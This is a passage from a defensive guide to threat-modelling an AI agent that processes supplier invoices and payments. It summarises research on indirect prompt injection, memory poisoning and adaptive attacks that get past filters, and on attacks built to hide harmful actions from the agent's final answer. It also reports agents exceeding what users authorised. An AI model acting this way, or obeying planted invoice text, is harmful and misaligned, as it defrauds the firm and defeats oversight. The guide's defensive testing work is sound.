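Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention to approval requests because they get so many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and a later Anthropic article gives 97 per cent.

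Those figures alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 per cent of the commands if 97 per cent were harmless. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more telling. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either switched permission checks off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Almost half of active command-line users have written standing approvals, many of them broad enough to permit nearly any command.

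Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern. Still, people seem to engage more with one question about a whole piece of work than with a long series of small ones. For its supplier emails, the invoice firm could have a manager approve the wording of each standard letter once instead of approving hundreds of near-identical messages.

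False alarms wear reviewers down too, as they do with drift alarms. In the invoice firm's exception queue, 324 of the 500 flagged invoices are correct, so the firm should remove any rule that causes many of the false alarms and catches almost none of the real errors.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only "Invoice 8841 matches its order, approve?" has nothing to check. For each flagged invoice, the screen should show:

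- the original invoice, with the extracted values marked on it
- the purchase order that authorises the payment
- the exact change the workflow will make, including the payee, account and amount
- the reason for the flag, such as "the amount is 600 euros above the order"

The reason given for a flag tells the reviewer where to look, but it can also lead them to check the flagged amount and miss that the supplier is wrong. Showing the whole page, not just a cropped amount, gives the reviewer some chance of noticing a line that the model skipped. *For the record* points out that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

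The model's own summary is weak evidence that its output is correct, because the summary usually contains the same error. If the extraction model has read 1,250 euros as 12,500, its summary will also give 12,500. An instruction hidden in the invoice could also influence the summary, which is a form of what OWASP lists as human-agent trust exploitation.

Anthropic's automatic check sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of tool calls, the check did worse on a test of actions that exceeded what users wanted. The drawback of leaving them out is that the check can't tell whether the agent found a detail, such as a job number, or made it up, so a human reviewer needs the original source.

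Explanations don't reliably help reviewers either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Highlighting the total on a scanned invoice makes checking that easy, unlike a paragraph of the agent's reasons for treating a surcharge as valid.

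Reviewers also rely less on the AI if they have to decide before seeing its answer. The invoice firm could ask the clerk to type the total from the invoice before showing the model's figure. This takes longer, but the clerk does the same work whether the model was right or wrong. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring some people to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure led them to reject fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. A form that requires an explanation for every rejection but only a click for approval could have the same effect.

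Reviewers should also be able to see who authorised an action. Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a piece of work, which didn't clearly permit overwriting its history. A clerk could make the same mistake by accepting a supplier's emailed claim that purchasing had agreed to a surcharge.

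### Review capacity

Automation can produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

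Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

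The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. Automated review may have filled the gap, or the lost human reviews may not have been catching much. The damage may also not have appeared yet, since He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. They studied only one company, which had adopted AI enthusiastically.

They recommend planning review capacity, with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. If the invoice firm's volume also grew 3.1 times, its flagged 5 per cent would become 1,550 invoices. A clerk with the same 25 hours would have 58 seconds for each, and would probably check less without telling anyone. Setting a minimum time per invoice and letting the queue grow would be safer, because the shortage would then show up as late payments. Managers could then hire someone, improve the checks or decide openly which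 invoices no longer need human review.

### When approval should be mandatory

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The case for prior approval is strongest for irreversible actions, because a later review can't undo the harm. Approval can also stop harmful actions whose causes nobody predicted, provided the approver can see that something is wrong.

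The opposing argument is that routine approval gives false assurance. If a clerk approves 500 payments a day by clicking a button, the firm's records list each one as checked by a person. A manager might then raise the 5,000-euro limit or drop the reconciliation with purchase orders, in the belief that someone looks at every payment. That would leave the firm less safe than if it had never added the approval step. The agencies themselves warn that agentic processes can move faster than people can monitor them.

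The two positions are compatible if the firm reserves approval for a small number of consequential decisions. Approval is worth requiring when requests are infrequent, the approver has time and evidence from outside the workflow, and refusing is as easy as agreeing. It gives false assurance when requests arrive constantly, nearly all are fine, and the approver sees only what the model has written. Human approval doesn't suit an action that is both frequent and dangerous, so the firm should restrict the action with technical limits or stop automating it.

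In automatic mode, Anthropic's software returns to manual approval after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It says the automatic check may be a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

The invoice firm should require human approval for changes to bank details, invoices above the limit and payments to new suppliers. At ten minutes each, the 60 monthly invoices from new suppliers would take ten hours to review. Ten minutes is enough time for a clerk to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice, and that call can reveal a fraud that the invoice alone would not. If nobody answers an approval request, the payment should wait, even when the supplier is pressing for it.

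## Combining and testing the controls

Human approval covers only a few of the invoice firm's payments, and every other control has gaps too, so the firm needs controls that don't all fail in the same cases. The table shows each control's main effect on each kind of failure. "Prevents" means the control stops at least some failures from happening, "detects" means it reveals them, and "limits" means it reduces the damage.

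| Control | Wrong but plausible output | Excessive agency | Injected instructions | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, ranges and cross-field rules | Detects | No help | Detects | Detects |
| Payment code compares the amount with the purchase order | Detects | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Second model as judge | Detects | No help | Detects | Detects |
| Separate accounts with least privilege | No help | Prevents | Limits | Limits |
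| Cap on payments to new suppliers | Limits | Limits | Limits | No help |
| Injection filter | No help | No help | Prevents | No help |
| Provenance labels and policy engine | No help | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Monitor that compares actions with the task | No help | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Approval of bank changes, large invoices and new suppliers | Detects | Limits | Limits | No help |
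| Notes that code only adds to, with sources and expiry dates | No help | No help | Limits | Prevents |
| Pinned versions | No help | No help | No help | Prevents |
| Seeded cases and weekly samples | Detects | No help | Detects | Detects |
| Stored originals and earlier versions | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Nothing in the table prevents wrong outputs, so the firm must catch them or accept the consequences. Only the filter prevents injections, and attackers who adapt to a filter usually get past it. For each serious threat, the firm should therefore have at least one control in ordinary code that limits the damage, and a detector that uses different information. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports similar advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To stop a confused deputy, an organisation needs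 to combine delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions.

A further control adds value only by catching errors the others miss. Suppose reconciliation leaves 60 errors a month and the firm is considering a model judge that would reject 1,470 correct invoices. At three minutes each, checking those rejections would take 73.5 hours and cost about 2,750 euros. If one error in ten costs 150 euros, as assumed before, even a judge that caught all 60 errors would save only about 900 euros, so this firm should leave it out.

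### One false claim, from invoice to payment

The firm can see how the controls work together by tracing the invented fuel surcharge again, this time from a false line in an established supplier's invoice. A month after that invoice, the supplier bills 4,600 euros for a 4,000-euro order, and the matching agent accepts the difference because the surcharge claim is in the supplier notes.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning attacks into three stages. The system has to write the false information to memory, retrieve it later and use it, so preventing any one of these stops the attack.

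| Point in the chain | Control | Does it break the chain? |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Injection filter | Probably not, because the line contains no instruction |
| The notes job writes down the claim | Code adds the source and an expiry date | No, but later readers can see that the claim came from the supplier |
| The matching agent retrieves the note | Notes expire after 90 days | No, the second invoice arrives too soon |
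| The agent uses the note to accept 4,600 euros | Policy that untrusted notes can't justify a higher payment | Yes, if the note still has its label |
| The code prepares the payment | Comparison with the purchase order | Yes, if the order is still for 4,000 euros |
| A clerk reviews the mismatch | Original documents and a call to purchasing | Yes, unless the clerk accepts the note as proof |
| The bank has paid | Weekly sample of 300 invoices | No, but there is a 12 per cent chance of discovering the overpayment |

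*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, reports a filter that failed this way. The filter removed nearly all of a standard injected instruction but let through an adapted bill that contained only payment details and a notice of a new account, and the agent paid the attacker.

Telling the notes job to ignore unconfirmed claims wouldn't be a reliable fix either. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted false memories in assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently. Separate accounts don't help because every step stays within its permissions. A digital signature on the payment wouldn't help either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's protocol for payments by agents, points out that signatures protect a payment's execution but not the reasoning that led to it.

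Several of these controls can fail for the same reason:

- The payment code, the clerk and the weekly sample all rely on the purchase order. If someone in purchasing changes it to 4,600 euros after an email from the supplier, all three will pass the payment.
- The agent and the clerk may both believe the supplier notes.
- The filter and a model judge are both language models, so the same wording may fool both.
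- The expiry date and the payment policy rely on the code that labels the notes. If someone imports old notes without labels, neither works.

Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, one wrong payment in 1,000 gets past all three. If 2 per cent of wrong payments come with a wrong purchase order that defeats every check, at least 20 in 1,000 get through. The firm can look for weaknesses by running the chain in a test copy and switching off one control at a time. This won't reveal errors in information that several controls share, so the firm should also corrupt that information in the test copy.

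### Testing output checks and permissions

To test the output checks, the firm plants known errors in copies of real invoices and records which checks catch each one. The errors should include missing lines as well as wrong values. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests both kinds of error in documents written by models, using hidden text that tells the model to omit or falsify facts. The attacks leave known markers in the output, so a program can score the results.

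Recording the result for each error also shows whether two checks miss the same ones, which their separate catch rates can't reveal.

Testing for excessive agency requires a copy of the whole workflow, with invented suppliers, a simulated bank and no connection to the live systems. A tester uses each step's credentials to try everything the mandate forbids, such as editing bank details or scheduling a payment of 5,001 euros. The test doesn't involve a model and the permission checks are deterministic, so one attempt at each forbidden action gives good evidence of whether it is blocked. The tester should also try combinations of actions, such as splitting a 9,000-euro invoice into two.

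Next, the tester gives the agent jobs that it can't finish within its mandate, such as processing an invoice with no matching order. These tests need many runs because the agent's behaviour varies. Planting canaries also helps. These are records or passwords that no step has any reason to use, so any use of one shows that an agent has gone beyond its limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists canaries among the methods that three US agencies suggest.

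*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises organisations to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. It recommends using AI systems for this only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use that term.

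### Testing injections and long runs

Injection tests have to adapt to the model and its defences. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked with the UK's AISI to adapt attacks to a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the AgentDojo benchmark. They developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and measured them on others. The best existing attack had succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three environments.

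In another test, CAISI tried five injected tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. The invoice firm should do the same, because an average could hide a successful attack on payments among many failed attempts to send emails.

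The firm should also score what the workflow did rather than what the agent reported. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition organised with AISI, CAISI and several AI companies. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

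After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an openly available model, but on none of the closed commercial models. A firm that tested a closed model with only these attacks could get an excellent result that was little evidence of security. Attacks that beat the more resistant models are better test material because, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, they often work on weaker models, while the reverse is uncommon.

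*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has a test that the invoice firm could adapt directly. An agent has to find fraud in a set of invoices, and the testers plant a note, made to look like guidance from the accounts department, with instructions to dismiss certain bank-account mismatches as leftovers from a data migration. An agent that follows the note can still produce a correctly formatted report, so the tester has to compare the report with a list of the real frauds.

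The firm can also replace the model with a short script that always does the worst thing its tools allow, such as approving every invoice. If the payment code still blocks every overcharge, that result doesn't depend on how inventive the testers were or which model the firm uses.

To test for drift, the invoice firm needs long simulated runs. *MemoryDojo* (2026) runs an agent through a series of sessions and updates its memory after each one. The testers insert hostile text in one session and leave at least one more session for it to take effect. The firm could simulate a year of nightly updates, plant the surcharge claim on night 20 and track payments until the end. A second run without the claim would show how much the notes deteriorate on their own. The simulation needs its own clock so that the expiry dates take effect.

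Testers should introduce the false information in more than one way. *MemForm* (2026) distinguishes writing false content directly into memory, falsifying the evidence from which an agent forms memories, and giving the agent experiences that lead it to form an overly broad rule. For the invoice firm, a tester could edit the notes, put a false claim in an invoice, or send several genuine surcharges for one type of delivery and see whether the agent starts accepting them for all types. Editing the notes is the easiest, but it doesn't test the notes job.

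### What a clean result means

If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. This uses the same arithmetic as for the weekly samples, where the limit for n clean trials is roughly 3/n. A 1 per cent failure rate would still mean 100 failures a month among 10,000 invoices.

Published tests are often much smaller. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tests an agent that orders stock after reading an invoice controlled by an attacker. The attack failed in all 15 trials on each of three models, but 15 failures on one model are consistent with a true success rate as high as 18 per cent. The scoring also counted an attack as successful only if the agent ordered more than 10,000 of an item, so an unwanted order for 9,000 would have been scored as safe.

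The calculation requires independent trials. If the firm runs ten invoices 30 times each, it learns a lot about those ten but much less about the rest. A simulated year of 240 nightly updates is closer to one trial than to 240, because each night starts with the notes from the night before.

It also assumes that future cases resemble the tests, which isn't true of injections. The same Claude model looked fairly resistant when 11 per cent of attacks succeeded and very weak when 81 per cent did. In the competition, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Injection tests can therefore reveal faults to fix, but a series of failed attacks doesn't establish a safe rate.

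The competition's percentages don't show how often real attacks succeed either. Participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew which action to cause. But they had only one place to insert text and one turn to succeed, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several exchanges. Organisers have repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so newer models have faced newer attacks.

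### Gaps in the published guidance

Official guidance on testing has expanded in 2026 but leaves much of this work to the firm. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on running benchmarks and reporting the results, and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, excludes adversarial testing, agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its best-practice document. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what the firm needs because it provides a four-stage method the firm can use to design its own assessment, but it is also a draft.

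The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has a gap that matters for record-keeping. It defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed, and it counts an attacker's text as an instruction. If the matching agent changed a supplier's bank details on its own, that could count as a control incident. If it made the same change because of hidden text in an invoice, the injection would be the primary cause and the definition wouldn't apply. The distinction may be useful to the guidance's main audience, organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. But the invoice firm loses the same money either way, so its register should include both kinds of event.

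The payments benchmark *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) measures fraud detection by agents that spend money, but its developers haven't released the part that adapts attacks to a defence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and that small changes in wording can alter their results. They say these limitations make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That seems too pessimistic for the invoice firm's permission checks, which a tester can verify directly, but fair for the agent's judgement.

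### A complete register entry

A risk register lists each threat with its rating, controls and owner. Here is an entry for the false surcharge, with invented test results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A false claim in a supplier's invoice or email enters the supplier notes and leads the matching agent to accept an overcharge |
| Kinds of failure | Wrong but plausible output, drift, and injection if the text contains an instruction |
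| Sources | Dishonest supplier, or an accident in which the notes job records a one-off surcharge as permanent |
| Path | Mailbox, notes job, supplier notes, matching agent, payment code |
| Risk before controls | Likelihood High, impact Moderate, score 6 |
| Controls | Payment code refuses amounts more than 2 per cent above the order. Code labels every note with its source and expiry date. A monthly report adds up small differences for each supplier. |
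| Shared cause of failure | The payment check and the monthly report both rely on the purchase order |
| Tests | No overpayment above 2 per cent in 300 separate simulations with different suppliers and claims. With a script approving every invoice, the payment code refused all 40 overcharges. When a tester changed the order as well, the firm paid the full overcharge. |
| Action | From now on, a second member of the purchasing team must approve any price increase on an existing order |
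| Residual risk | Likelihood Low, impact Moderate, score 2. A supplier billing 50,000 euros a month could still overcharge by about 1,000 euros before the monthly report. |
| Control owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Decision | Finance director accepts the risk from 2 November 2026 to 30 April 2027, as long as known losses stay below 1,000 euros a month |
| Reopen early if | The firm changes the model, the notes job, the 2 per cent margin or the way staff edit orders, or if an overpayment gets through |

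The finance director signs because the losses come out of the finance budget and the director can stop the payments. The engineer who built the workflow can explain the risk but shouldn't be the one to accept it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the October guidance similarly advises starting or resuming an agent only when leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. The decision is easier to enforce if it states a limit in euros instead of the word "Low".

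If nobody with that authority will sign, the firm should reduce the workflow's scope or leave it switched off. The firm could start with invoices under 500 euros from established suppliers and raise the limit after a few months of good results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access gradually.

The threat model is good enough for launch when it has an entry for every path to a payment or an outgoing email, someone has tested the controls in each entry, and a named person has accepted the remaining risk.

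### When to reopen the threat model

| Event | What the firm has to redo |
|---|---|
| New tool | The inventory, the mandate and the permission tests for every step that can call the tool |
| New input source | The list of who can write to it, the paths from it to payments and emails, and the injection tests |
| New model version | The seeded errors, injection tests and long runs, plus a review of the step's permissions |
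| Incident | The affected entry and every other entry that relies on the control that failed |

A firm should treat a near-miss the same way as an incident. If a clerk happens to notice a false surcharge just before payment, the firm has lost nothing, but its controls have failed. Before restarting the workflow after an incident, the firm should check that its monitors, logs, allow lists and shutdown mechanism work.

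A newly reported attack method can also be a reason to reopen the threat model. Van hamme and colleagues point out that an attack tree makes this easier, because the analyst can find the objectives that the new method affects and the scenarios that depend on them, and leave the rest of the tree unchanged.

Some firms write a threat model but don't use it. One sign is that the map omits a tool added last month, or that the latest test is older than the AI model now in use. Another is that a risk is owned by "the team" or by someone who has left the company. It is also a sign if every residual risk is rated Low and no test has ever led to a change. To check its threat model, the invoice firm could pick a control from the register, switch it off in the test copy and rerun the tests for that entry. If they all still pass, either another control prevents the same failure or the tests never checked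 this one.
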